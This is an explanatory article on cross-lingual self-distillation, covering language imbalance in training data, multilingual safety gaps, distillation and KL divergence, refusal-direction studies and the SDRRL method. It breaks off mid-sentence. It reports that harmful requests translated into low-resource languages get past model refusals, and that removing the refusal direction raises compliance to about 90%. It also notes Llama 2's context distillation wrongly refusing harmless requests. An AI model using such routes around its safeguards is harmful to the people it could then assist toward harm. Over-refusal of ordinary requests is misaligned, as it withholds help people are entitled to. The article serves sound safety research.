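# Cross-lingual self-distillation: teaching a language model's weaker languages from its stronger one

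## What is cross-lingual self-distillation, and what gap is it meant to close?

Cross-lingual self-distillation is a family of methods for training a large language model to do in a weaker language what it already does in a stronger one. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually answer better in English than in languages with little digital text, such as Javanese or Twi. They also refuse harmful requests more reliably in English. With these methods, developers don't need native speakers to write thousands of example answers or a more capable model to supply them, although some versions use machine translation.

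### Unequal text, unequal answers

A language model learns its languages during pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across an enormous body of text. English dominates that text. *Enhancing Multilingual Capabilities of Large Language Models through Self-Distillation from Resource-Rich Languages* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the pre-training data for Llama 2, the open model Meta released in 2023, held 897 times as many English tokens as Japanese ones. This matches the language table in Meta's own paper, *Llama 2* (2023), which lists English at 89.70% of the data and Japanese at 0.10%. But Meta rounded the Japanese share to two decimals, so the true ratio could be anywhere between about 850 and 945, and the table seems to count documents rather than tokens.

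Few developers publish such a table. Takase and Honda (2026), in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, therefore estimated the mix in newer models by having each one generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and counting how many were in each language. They checked the method on Llama 2, whose real proportions are public, and the estimated ranking of languages agreed well with the real one (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two model sizes). This supports the order of the languages more than the exact percentages. They estimate that English makes up 92.3% of the training text of Llama 3.1, 74.9% of that of Google's Gemma 3 and 73.4% of that of Alibaba's Qwen 3. By comparison, English makes up 43.0% of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages from which developers draw much of their data.

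Models give weaker answers in some languages even when the task has little to do with language. On school arithmetic problems translated from English, Takase and Honda found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 solved 78.8% in English and 53.2% in Japanese. Qwen3-32B, a larger and newer model, solved 95.6% in English and 74.4% in Swahili. The amount of text available in a language can't fully explain these gaps, because Gemma 3 did better in Swahili (84.4%) than in Japanese (75.6%), which has far more text on the web.

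Researchers call a language resource-rich, or high-resource, if it has abundant training text, and low-resource if it has little digital text. Schlaepfer (2026) points out in *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Should Tackle the AI Language Gap* that "low-resource" refers to the amount of data, not the number of speakers. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) classifies languages by their share of Common Crawl, with high-resource languages above 1%, medium-resource languages between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource languages below 0.1%. Bengali is low-resource by this measure despite having some 285 million native speakers.

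Weaker refusals also stem from fine-tuning, the stage after pre-training. In this stage, developers train the model further on a much smaller, selected set of examples so that it follows instructions and declines harmful ones. Deng and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch between the two stages. Pre-training gives the model a working command of many languages, but safety fine-tuning has mainly used English, so the model can understand a harmful request in Bengali without having learned to refuse it in that language.

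Safety research also focuses mostly on English. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research*, reviewed nearly 300 publications from the main computational linguistics conferences and counted 118 English-only safety papers in 2024, against 35 that covered any other language. Of the 24 top-ranking models with published system reports that they examined, 20 offered wide multilingual support, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in several languages.

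### How researchers found the safety gap in 2023

The first measurements of unsafe answers by language date from 2023 and cover models that OpenAI and others have long since replaced. Deng and colleagues chose 15 difficult English prompts, machine-translated them into 30 languages and put them to ChatGPT. The share of unsafe answers rose from about 11% in high-resource languages to about 55% in low-resource ones. They then had native speakers translate a broader set of 315 harmful prompts into nine languages, three each from the high-, medium- and low-resource classes, and graded every answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or off-topic). The rates below are the share of all answers graded unsafe.

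| Unsafe rate in Deng and colleagues | English | High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.63% | 4.34% | 11.32% | 14.92% |
| GPT-4 | 0.95% | 3.60% | 4.13% | 10.16% |

The figures rise from left to right, but less regularly than the averages suggest. Each class has only three languages, so a single language can determine whether the pattern appears. ChatGPT's figure for Bengali was 28.25%, and without Bengali the low-resource average would drop to about 8.3%, below the medium-resource average.

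In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) tested a different set of 520 harmful instructions and found that GPT-4 complied with under 1% in English and 53% in Zulu. The figure rose to 79% when they counted an instruction as successful if it worked in any one of four low-resource languages. They attributed this to safety training that had not generalised to languages the model could still use. They class Bengali as a mid-resource language, unlike Deng and colleagues, so the two studies' low-resource averages are not directly comparable.

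A third study, *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023), found the gap in widely spoken languages too. It tested four models in ten of the world's most widely spoken languages. ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the English prompts, to an average of 15.9% across the other nine languages and to 37.4% in Bengali. The other three models had higher rates in English, between 6.0% and 14.6%, and also had higher averages in the other languages. Wang and colleagues note that a language with very many speakers can still be scarce in a training set; Chinese made up 0.13% of Llama 2's. The gap has persisted in models released since 2023, and Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) take it as their starting point in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*.

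### Teacher and student

A fine-tuning example normally consists of a question and a finished answer. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make each token of the answer more probable, given the question and the tokens before it. The answer has to come from a human writer, an existing dataset or another model.

*On-policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) defines distillation as training one model, the student, to replicate the knowledge of another, the teacher, on some set of tasks. The usual purpose is to produce a smaller model that costs less to run. In the paper's experiments, the teacher had about 3 billion parameters and the smallest student had 77 million.

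The student can train on answers the teacher writes, as if they came from a dataset, or it can learn from the teacher's next-token probabilities. At every position, a language model computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, and a program then picks one. A finished answer shows only the tokens that were picked, while the full list of probabilities also shows which other tokens were likely and which were very unlikely, giving the student much more to learn from at each position.

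A separate choice is which text to train on. In off-policy training, the text comes from the teacher or from a fixed dataset. (A model's "policy" is its way of choosing the next token.) The student therefore trains only on good text. In use it has to continue its own text, and an early mistake leads to contexts it never saw in training, where it makes more mistakes. In on-policy training, the student writes the answer itself, flaws included, and at every position the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given for the next token after what the student has written so far.

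Agarwal and colleagues compared on-policy distillation with standard off-policy methods on summarisation, translation and arithmetic, and found that it produced 1.7 to 2.1 times as much improvement. They note that the student must already write text of adequate quality for the teacher to give useful feedback. The method is therefore poorly suited to languages in which the model can barely form a sentence.

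### Measuring the distance between two sets of probabilities

To train on probabilities, one needs a number for how far the student is from the teacher. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q over the same words w it is

D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) · ln( P(w) / Q(w) ).

Each word contributes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under P to its probability under Q, weighted by its probability under P. The sum is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Because the weights come from P, swapping P and Q changes the result.

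Suppose, for simplicity, that the answer to a harmful request can begin with one of only two words, the first opening a refusal and the second opening compliance. The teacher gives these words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, while the student gives them 0.3 and 0.7.

| Direction | Contribution of "refuse" | Contribution of "comply" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher to student, D(teacher ‖ student) | 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.3) = 0.989 | 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.7) = −0.195 | about 0.79 |
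| Student to teacher, D(student ‖ teacher) | 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.9) = −0.330 | 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.1) = 1.362 | about 1.03 |

The teacher-to-student value, also called forward KL, is large because the student gives too little probability to a word the teacher favours, so it penalises omissions. The student-to-teacher value, or reverse KL, is large because the student puts most of its probability on a word the teacher considers unlikely, and it penalises the student for doing so. The difference between the two values grows as the teacher becomes more certain. If the teacher's probability for compliance falls from 0.1 to 0.001 while the student's stays the same, the teacher-to-student value rises only to about 1.20, while the student-to-teacher value rises to about 4.22.

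With only two words, forward and reverse KL push the student the same way, because probability that leaves "comply" can only go to "refuse". They differ in a real vocabulary of many thousands of tokens. Forward KL makes the student spread its probability over everything the teacher might write, which *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) calls mode-covering behaviour. Reverse KL lets the student settle on the teacher's most likely continuations, which is known as mode-seeking behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues found that a small student trained with forward KL can assign probability to words the teacher would hardly ever use, which makes its text worse. Reverse KL tends to produce better but less varied text. They concluded that the best direction depends on the task.

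On-policy training can use either direction of KL divergence. Agarwal and colleagues use forward KL in their basic on-policy objective, whereas *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) uses reverse KL. A description of a distillation method therefore has to include both where the training text comes from and the direction of the divergence.

### One model in both roles

In self-distillation, the same model is both teacher and student. The student can learn only if the two differ in some way, most often in their input. If both received the same input at the same stage of training, their probabilities would be identical, the divergence would be zero, and training would not change the model.

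Meta used this technique, which it called context distillation, in the safety training of Llama 2. Its engineers put a short instruction to behave responsibly in front of hard requests, collected the safer answers, and fine-tuned the model on those answers with the instruction removed. The model learned to behave as though the instruction were always there. But when the original answer was already good, the new one was often vaguer, and the model wrongly refused harmless requests more often. Meta therefore used the technique only on adversarial requests, and kept a new answer only when a separate scoring model rated it above the old one.

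Information that the teacher sees in training and the student does not is called privileged context. In mathematics it can be the worked solution, the case that *Correcting or Continuing?* describes. Cross-lingual self-distillation uses the resource-rich language for the same purpose: **the model sees a question in English when it acts as teacher, and in the target language when it acts as student.** (The target language is the weaker one, which the training should improve.)

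Multilingual Self-Distillation (MSD), by Qin and colleagues, shows the method in its simplest form. The student receives a harmful request in a language such as Bengali. The teacher receives the same request in both Bengali and English, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in Bengali. In the on-policy form, the student writes a reply, the student and teacher each assign probabilities at every position in that reply, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, which stay fixed. If the English version leads the teacher to refuse, the student learns to start refusing when given only the Bengali. SDRRL, by Zhang and colleagues, is instead off-policy and trains the model on translations of its own English answers.

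Their approach resembles an older one, translate-then-fine-tune, in which developers translate an English training set and train the model on the result. In their approach, though, the model learns from its own answers rather than from a dataset's, which may not match anything the model would say. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on translated datasets brings limited gains and can even harm the model's English.

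Distillation from a larger or outside model differs more sharply, because an outside teacher can pass on things the student never knew. In self-distillation, the student learns only from the model's own English behaviour, so if the model refuses a harmless question in English, the student will learn that mistake too. But the developer doesn't need access to a stronger model, and because the teacher and student share a vocabulary, their probabilities can be compared token by token.

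Cross-lingual self-distillation is therefore poorly suited to some deficits. Takase and Honda compared the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 with a version that other developers had trained further on about 210 billion tokens of Japanese. The further-trained model solved 60.0% of arithmetic problems translated into Japanese, up from 53.2% for the original. On questions that require knowledge of Japan, the score rose from 30.7% to 58.3%. That knowledge came from the Japanese text. A teacher that lacks it in English cannot pass it on, whereas the model already has arithmetic skills and refusal behavior in English.

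### The test sets

Experiments on these methods draw repeatedly on six collections of questions. The first four test ability and the last two test safety.

- **Belebele**: multiple-choice questions about short passages, with four options each, in 122 languages.
- **FLORES**: sentences from Wikipedia with parallel translations in 204 languages, for scoring machine translation.
- **MGSM**: grade-school mathematics problems in English and in translation, with ten other languages from German to Telugu.
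- **MMMLU**: translations of MMLU, an English multiple-choice examination that spans school, university and professional subjects.
- **XSafety**: the collection of Wang and colleagues, with 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages, covering 14 kinds of safety problem.
- **MultiJail**: the 315 harmful prompts of Deng and colleagues, in English and nine other languages.

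## Why might a skill the model has in English carry over to another language?

Cross-lingual self-distillation assumes that a model uses some of the same internal computation for different languages. If arithmetic in English and Swahili shares most of its computation, training only has to connect the Swahili question to a skill the model already has. Otherwise, the model would have to learn Swahili arithmetic from scratch, and its English answers would be little help. The evidence for sharing is good for languages with plenty of text, but much weaker for the languages that most need help.

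### Reading the middle layers

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers called an activation (4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama 2), which the next layer adjusts. A last step turns the final activation into probabilities for the next token. With a technique called the logit lens, researchers apply that step to the activation at a middle layer to see which word the model would produce if it stopped there.

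Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, examined which word each layer of Llama 2 would predict. They gave the model a short list of words with their translations, for example from French to Chinese, and left the last translation blank. When the last word was "fleur", the final layer correctly gave the Chinese character for "flower", but the middle layers gave the English word. Across many such prompts, neither the Chinese nor the English answer had any noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The probability of the English answer then rose sharply, and the Chinese answer overtook it only near the final layer.

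Wendler and colleagues suggested that the model's middle layers hold abstract concepts, which lie closer to English words than to Chinese ones because the training data is English-heavy. They preferred this explanation to the idea that the model translates everything into English and back.

Later work fits the idea that languages share internal representations better than the idea that the model literally translates through English. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) had two 8-billion-parameter models translate 400 words into 36 languages. English accounted for only 48.5% of the correct middle-layer answers in Llama 3.1 and 30.7% in Aya 23, a more multilingual model. Most of the rest were in other well-resourced languages, and the mix hardly depended on the target language. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025)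 compares models trained on different proportions of English and reports that shared representations form even when no language dominates. It also finds that changing a small set of features in the last layers switches the output language, which suggests that the model determines the content of its output before the language.

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) finds that models reuse only some of the same circuitry across languages for subject–verb agreement (the rule behind "she walks" but "they walk"), mostly between languages that mark agreement on the verb. It covers 29 languages and five model families. In contrast, *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) finds shared mechanisms rather than language-specific ones for the grammar it tests in 15 languages. If models share circuitry when languages require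 the same operation, arithmetic should be a good candidate for transfer, because the sum is the same in every language.

### One direction for refusals

Refusals leave a measurable trace in the activations. To find it, researchers average a model's activations over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless requests, and subtract:

r = (mean activation on harmful requests) − (mean activation on harmless requests).

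The result, r, is the **refusal direction**. If the model depends on this direction to refuse, removing it from the activations should eliminate refusals, and adding it should produce more. Experiments in English had already shown both effects.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether the same direction works across languages. (This is a different group from the one that built XSafety.) They built a dataset, PolyRefuse, by machine-translating English prompts into 13 languages: German, Dutch, French, Spanish, Italian, Polish, Russian, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Thai and Yoruba. They gave the models 572 harmful test prompts in each language, translated the answers back into English, and used an automatic classifier to count how often the models complied. The table gives the compliance rates before any change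 to the activations, for seven of the 14 languages.

| Harmful requests complied with | English | German | Chinese | Thai | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.9% | 3.5% | 11.9% | 10.0% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.6% | 13.5% | 14.9% | 21.0% | 22.2% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.4% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 4.5% | 5.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Removing the English direction sharply raised compliance in all the other languages. Directions taken from German, Chinese or Thai worked nearly as well. Removing any one of them raised compliance to around 90% or more in the languages where the models had mostly refused. Adding the English direction lowered compliance, and in Gemma 2 it fell to zero in most languages. Yoruba was the exception, where it fell only from 58% to 28%.

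Wang and colleagues explain this by showing that the refusal directions of different languages are roughly parallel. They argue that models still comply with harmful requests more often in Korean than in English because harmful and harmless requests form less distinct groups outside English, which weakens the refusal signal. This can't be the whole explanation. On their measure of separation, Llama 3.1 scored 0.50 in English and 0.22 in German. It scored higher in Yoruba than in German, at 0.32, yet it complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba.

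### The LoDNA study

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, August 2026) challenged the idea of a universal representation of harm. The researchers built the LoDNA dataset in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili from English questions that a model should decline to answer. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the questions, then wrote a second version of each that kept the harmful intent but used local expressions and settings.

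Their main measure comes from the model's activations on the prompts, not from its answers. They computed the English refusal direction, r(English), and the same difference between harmful and harmless prompts in the target language, r(target). They then calculated how much of the English direction the target language recovers:

retained component = [ r(English) · r(target) ] / [ r(English) · r(English) ] × 100%.

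The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A value of 100% means that harmful requests in the target language shift the activations along the English direction as far as English ones do. Zero means no shift along that direction, and a negative value means a shift the opposite way.

The measure combines how closely the two directions line up with how large the target-language difference is. Alignment is usually given as cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The retained component is the cosine multiplied by the ratio of the target-language difference's length to the English one's. For Swahili in Llama, the cosine is 0.46 and the Swahili difference is about 0.59 times as long as the English one, so the retained component is about 27%.

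| Retained component, literal translations | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5 | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the 12 values are below 10%, and six are negative. The main problem is poor alignment, because every cosine outside the Llama–Swahili pair is within 0.15 of zero. Local phrasing made little difference by comparison. Literal and localised prompts produced very similar directions within each language, and Swahili in Llama retained 27.7% with the localised prompts.

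These results are only correlations, because Oppong and colleagues did not change the activations to see whether behaviour changed. All their models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. They also warn that the models split Amharic words into many small fragments, which may distort the activations for reasons unrelated to safety. They report that the models gave standard refusal phrases an average probability of only about 1%, but this figure is less informative than it looks, because a model that writes garbled Hausa will give a low probability to any well-formed Hausa phrase.

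### Do the two findings conflict?

The two studies' findings mostly don't conflict, because they measure different things in languages of different strength. Wang and colleagues changed the activations and measured the effect on refusals. Oppong and colleagues measured how far ordinary requests move the activations. A direction can control refusals in a language even if requests in that language rarely trigger it. In Yoruba, for example, Gemma 2 already complied with 57% of harmful requests, and removing the English direction raised this to 87%, so most of the refusals it did give depended on that direction.

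Before calculating each language's direction, Wang and colleagues also dropped harmful prompts that the model did not tend to refuse. This is reasonable for isolating refusals, but it keeps only harmful prompts on which the safeguards already work. The LoDNA formula has no such filter.

The languages also differ in how much of Common Crawl they make up. Ten of the 14 languages in PolyRefuse each account for more than 1%, and only Yoruba falls below 0.1%. Swahili and Amharic are both below 0.1%. Resource labels can obscure these differences, and *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) points out that researchers disagree over whether Swahili is low- or mid-resource. The LoDNA results suggest that this depends partly on the model, since Swahili kept far more of the English signal in Llama than in Mistral or Qwen2.5.

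Two other studies suggest that transfer weakens gradually from strong languages to weak ones. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the PolyRefuse experiment on one model, Qwen2.5 14B, with three new languages. Unmodified, the model complied with 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Belarusian behaved much like English, in that removing its refusal direction raised English compliance to 93%. Removing the Bashkir direction left English compliance at 6%. Ivanova concludes that directions from Bashkir and Tajik don't reliably affect refusals in any language. This seems too strong for Tajik, because removing its direction raised compliance to 33% in English and 72% in Belarusian.

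Ivanova also found that the signals in Bashkir and Tajik align best with English at different layers from the one used for the English direction. The LoDNA figures in the table all come from layer 16, so they could miss a signal that is stronger at another layer.

Sarvam-30B, a model built for English and the major Indian languages, is at the other end of the gradient. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) compared its activations on harmful and harmless prompts in English and five Indian languages. At a middle layer, the English and Indian-language directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.9, and the Indian-language ones were roughly 60 to 65% as long. By the LoDNA formula, the retained component would be between 50 and 60%. The comparison is loose because the prompts and models differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that training on a language matters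 a great deal.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages and calculated one shared direction from ten high-resource languages. They then scored every request by its position along that direction. Within every language, harmful requests tended to score higher than harmless ones, and the scores separated the two with accuracy far above chance, even though the models refused far fewer of the harmful requests in weak languages.

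A small retained component is compatible with this result, because a small but consistent shift can still separate two groups. A negative component is hard to reconcile with it, and LoDNA reports negative values for both Swahili and Amharic in Qwen2.5. The two studies read that model at almost the same layer (15 and 16), so the discrepancy may come from the prompts. PolyRefuse compares explicit harmful instructions with general everyday tasks, which differ in subject as well as in harmfulness, so some of the separation that Aziz and colleagues found could come from the subject alone. Running both sets of prompts through the same model with the same direction would show whether the prompts are responsible.

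### Three kinds of failure

Self-distillation is suited to only some of the problems that can lower a model's refusal rate. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) found that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35 to 55% in four West African languages. The test had 14 prompts, so each one changes the rate by about seven percentage points. Even a much larger test of refusal rates wouldn't show whether the model misunderstood the requests, understood them but didn't treat them as harmful, or couldn't write a proper reply.

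**The model often does not understand requests in its weak languages.** *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) attributes most of the gap in reasoning scores to failures of understanding, especially in low-resource languages. In the word-translation experiment by Bafna and colleagues, Aya 23 did badly whenever the source word was in Telugu, even when translating into French. One possible cause is the way models split words into fragments. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes how a fragmented word can send too weak a signal to the shared circuits in the middle layers.

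Self-distillation is a poor remedy here. The teacher can get the meaning of a request from the English version, but the student has to recognise it from the target language alone. If a harmful and a harmless request in Twi produce nearly the same activations, training the model to refuse one will probably make it refuse the other too. In tests by Aziz and colleagues, Qwen2.5 7B already barely distinguished between harmful and harmless requests in Yoruba, refusing 43.5% of the harmful ones and 39.8% of the harmless ones. Such a model needs more text in the language, or many more translated sentence pairs, before safety training can help much.

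**The model understands the request but does not treat it as harmful.** In an example from Oppong and colleagues, Mistral answered a harmful request in coherent Swahili. Aziz and colleagues argue that this kind of failure explains much of the safety gap in the models they studied. Averaged over three models, refusals of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in high-resource languages to 43.9% in low-resource ones, even though the models' activations still distinguished harmful from harmless requests.

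Kompella and Mahajan found something similar in Sarvam-30B. The model represented harm similarly in all six languages, but the change in its activations that accompanied a refusal came later and pointed in a different direction. The parts of the network most associated with harmful requests overlapped much less between languages in the last layer than in the middle. When the researchers strengthened the harm signal throughout the reply, the model refused 65% of the harmful requests it had previously answered and only 4% of harmless ones.

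Self-distillation has the best chance of working when the model can already read a request in the weaker language and already refuses its English equivalent, because training then only needs to strengthen the link between understanding the request and refusing it. This may not take much data. Aziz and colleagues improved refusals in most cases with 64 examples per language, though they used steering, a rival method that adjusts the model's activations while it runs.

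**A model can find the right answer but fail to write it in the weaker language.** Bafna and colleagues counted how often a model found the right concept in its middle layers but failed to produce the word in the target language. This accounted for more than half of the errors in 65% of language pairs for Aya 23 and 78% for Llama 3.1. In safety tests, the same weakness can make a model look safer than it is. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) reports that the share of harmful answers from four smaller models fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in lower-resource languages. Refusals stayed at about 25%, while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%.

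On-policy self-distillation can't do much about this, because the teacher writes the target language no better than the student. Training on machine-translated answers, as SDRRL does, can help somewhat more, since the translation system supplies wording the model lacks. Refusals are easier to learn than useful answers because they are short and repetitive. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, finds that safety training transfers the ability to tell acceptable requests from unacceptable ones more easily than the ability to write about them. None of the versions it tests is safe, helpful and fluent at once.

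New safety datasets only partly fill the gap. *AfriGuard* (2026) covers ten African languages, including all four in LoDNA, and has roughly a thousand prompts in each of those four. These prompts can help teach and test refusals, but teaching a model to write fluently takes far more text, closer to the amount used to train the Japanese version of Llama 3.1 that Takase and Honda tested.

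## How does a model learn from translations of its own English answers?

Self-Distillation from Resource-Rich Languages (SDRRL) trains a model on machine translations of its own English answers. Zhang and colleagues presented the method in August 2024 as an improvement on translate-then-fine-tune, which instead translates the answers in an existing English dataset. Developers still widely use the older approach, and its faults explain most of SDRRL's design.

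### The trouble with translated training data

Few languages have large collections of questions and answers written by their own speakers, so developers translate English ones. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) describes this practice for Wolof, which has very little digital text. The project's developers chose Google Translate after comparing several systems, and native speakers rated the translations from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for the quality of the Wolof. The developers consider the translated data useful but imperfect, and they add material from native and bilingual sources.

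Translation errors are an obvious risk, and *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that they affect cross-lingual learning most in lower-resource settings. To catch errors, developers can use a quality estimator, a program that scores translations without correct versions for comparison, and discard the low-scoring sentences. *TranslatePsy-AfriSLM* (2026) compared three estimators on African languages and found that filtered data nearly always trained better translation models than randomly chosen data, but the gain was moderate and no single estimator was best. In *Just Go Parallel* (2025), filtering clearly improved English–Chinese translation, slightly improved English–Indonesian and did not help the other pairs.

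Even an accurate translation can sound unnatural. Linguists use the term "translationese" for text that is grammatical but keeps the patterns of the source language. Kunz (2026), in *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly*, measured how translated training data affects a model's Swedish. The test compares two versions of a sentence and records which one the model assigns a higher probability. One pair is "Låt oss ta en titt", a word-for-word rendering of "Let us take a look", and the more natural "Kom så kollar vi". Kunz tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that other developers had trained further on Scandinavian text, both before and after those developers fine-tuned it on machine-translated instructions.

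| How often the model preferred the better sentence | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Idiomatic Swedish over translationese | 82.1% | 59.7% |
| Correct idiom over an altered one | 94.1% | 88.9% |
| Intact sentence over one with a word missing or two words swapped | 98.6% | 98.2% |

The model kept its grammar but lost much of its command of natural Swedish. In two much smaller models, the preference for idiomatic phrasing over translationese fell to 50%, the level expected by chance, and much of the drop came early in fine-tuning. For these models, Kunz had asked the translation system for natural, idiomatic Swedish, and a check of 20 conversations had found little obvious translationese, so a quick inspection is a poor safeguard. However, the experiment had no comparison model fine-tuned on instructions originally written in Swedish. As Kunz also notes, some of the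 loss may therefore come from the formal style of instruction data rather than from translation.

The problem also has sources other than fine-tuning. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) found that smaller models often favour the translationese version of a sentence, and do so more when also given the English original. *Lost in Literalism* (2025) attributes literal phrasing in models' translations largely to translationese in their supervised training data. If developers then use a model trained on such text to translate the next dataset, that dataset can contain the same literal phrasing.

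Translation quality affects how well a model learns. In *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026), Kunz trained small models on English text that Google's Gemma 3 had translated from 24 languages, and compared them with models trained on native English. None of them predicted native English as well as the models trained on it. On ordinary web text, a model trained on 1 GB of native English had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, so lower is better) of 15.3, against 21.0 for the best model trained on 1 GB of translations. The better Gemma translated a language, the lower the resulting model's perplexity tended to be, with a correlation of −0.84 on one set of test texts. Systems translate into English better than into weaker languages, so Kunz regards these results as an upper bound on how well models would learn from translations into those languages.

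Translations are still useful for a language with little native text. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (2025) reports that models pre-trained on machine-translated Tamil, then on 2.5 billion tokens of native Tamil, outperformed models trained on 5 billion native tokens alone. It also reports that translated fine-tuning data works well for judging sentiment and logical inference, but less well for detecting toxic language, which depends more on culture.

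Translated questions also keep the cultural assumptions of the person who wrote them. In *The Art of Asking*, Mora, Aryabumi and colleagues (2025) give the example of an English request for Thanksgiving dishes. A model lists American food if the German translation keeps the word "Thanksgiving", but German food if it uses "Erntedankfest", the German harvest festival. They had Gemma 3 rewrite translated questions to suit 12 European languages and answer them in those languages, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the results. Training on culturally adapted questions instead of plain translations raised the average score on a multilingual version of MMLU from 52.5% to 57.9%. Scores on arithmetic problems also rose, from 56.2% to 66.0%, so knowledge of local customs can't be the whole explanation.

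*LuxInstruct* (2025) instead uses native text, pairing answers written in Luxembourgish with instructions in other languages so that the model does not learn to write machine-translated Luxembourgish. *Towards Open Foundation Language Model and Corpus for Macedonian* (2025) uses translated data that a language model corrects and people check, and adds 3,400 generated examples on Macedonian history, geography and other local subjects.

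Training on another language can also weaken the model's English. Zhang and colleagues found that the average English score on Belebele, the multiple-choice reading test, fell slightly, from 65.39% to 64.61%, but the model trained on translated Japanese fell to 61.01% and the one trained on translated Korean to 60.45%. Later studies suggest that developers can often avoid this. *Multi-SFT* (2026) trained nine models on a multilingual instruction dataset with much less English than usual, and reports that they kept most of their English ability. Four of the nine matched or beat the official versions in English. *MELLA* (2025), which covers models that handle images as well as text, found that training on one low-resource language left English and Chinese intact.

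### Building the SDRRL training set

Zhang and colleagues began with Stanford Alpaca, a public dataset of 52,002 English instructions, each with an answer. The model to be improved wrote its own English answers to the same instructions. The researchers then sampled at random from the dataset's answers and the model's own, with equal probability. An older OpenAI model had written the dataset's answers, which the researchers call "ground truth", so the mixture combines the answers of two models. The procedure doesn't check whether the model's own answers are correct.

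NLLB-200-3.3B, an open translation model from Meta, translated the questions and answers into the target language. A quality estimator called CometKiwi scored each translation, normally between 0 and 1, and the researchers rejected anything below 0.8. A language detector removed output in the wrong language.

Each question and answer now existed in two languages, so they could be paired in four ways. The table shows all four pairings for one harmless question, adapted from a Hungarian question that Zhang and colleagues used to test their model, with a shortened answer.

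| Question in | Answer in | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | What does DNA mean? | DNA is short for deoxyribonucleic acid. |
| Hungarian | English | Mit jelent a DNA? | DNA is short for deoxyribonucleic acid. |
| English | Hungarian | What does DNA mean? | A DNA a dezoxiribonukleinsav rövidítése. |
| Hungarian | Hungarian | Mit jelent a DNA? | A DNA a dezoxiribonukleinsav rövidítése. |

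Translate-then-fine-tune uses only the last combination. The English–English pair keeps the model practicing English. The two mixed pairs connect the languages directly, since the same Hungarian question leads to the same content in either language. Zhang and colleagues report that the model replied in the wrong language less often after training with the full method, even though that training includes English answers to Hungarian questions. Before training, the model had answered this Hungarian question in English.

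Next, the researchers mixed languages within the questions. Each word with an entry in a bilingual dictionary had a 15% chance of being replaced by its translation, so "Mit jelent a DNA?" might become "Mit mean a DNA?". They left the answers unchanged, so the model was trained to read mixed text but not to write it.

To counter awkward machine translations, they also gave the model some text that NLLB did not produce. They took 1,000 sentence pairs per language from OPUS-100, a public collection of translated sentences, and turned them into two exercises. The model translates sentences into or out of English, and it completes target-language sentences cut off at a random point.

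The training set therefore has six parts: the four language combinations, the translation exercises and the completion exercises. The loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

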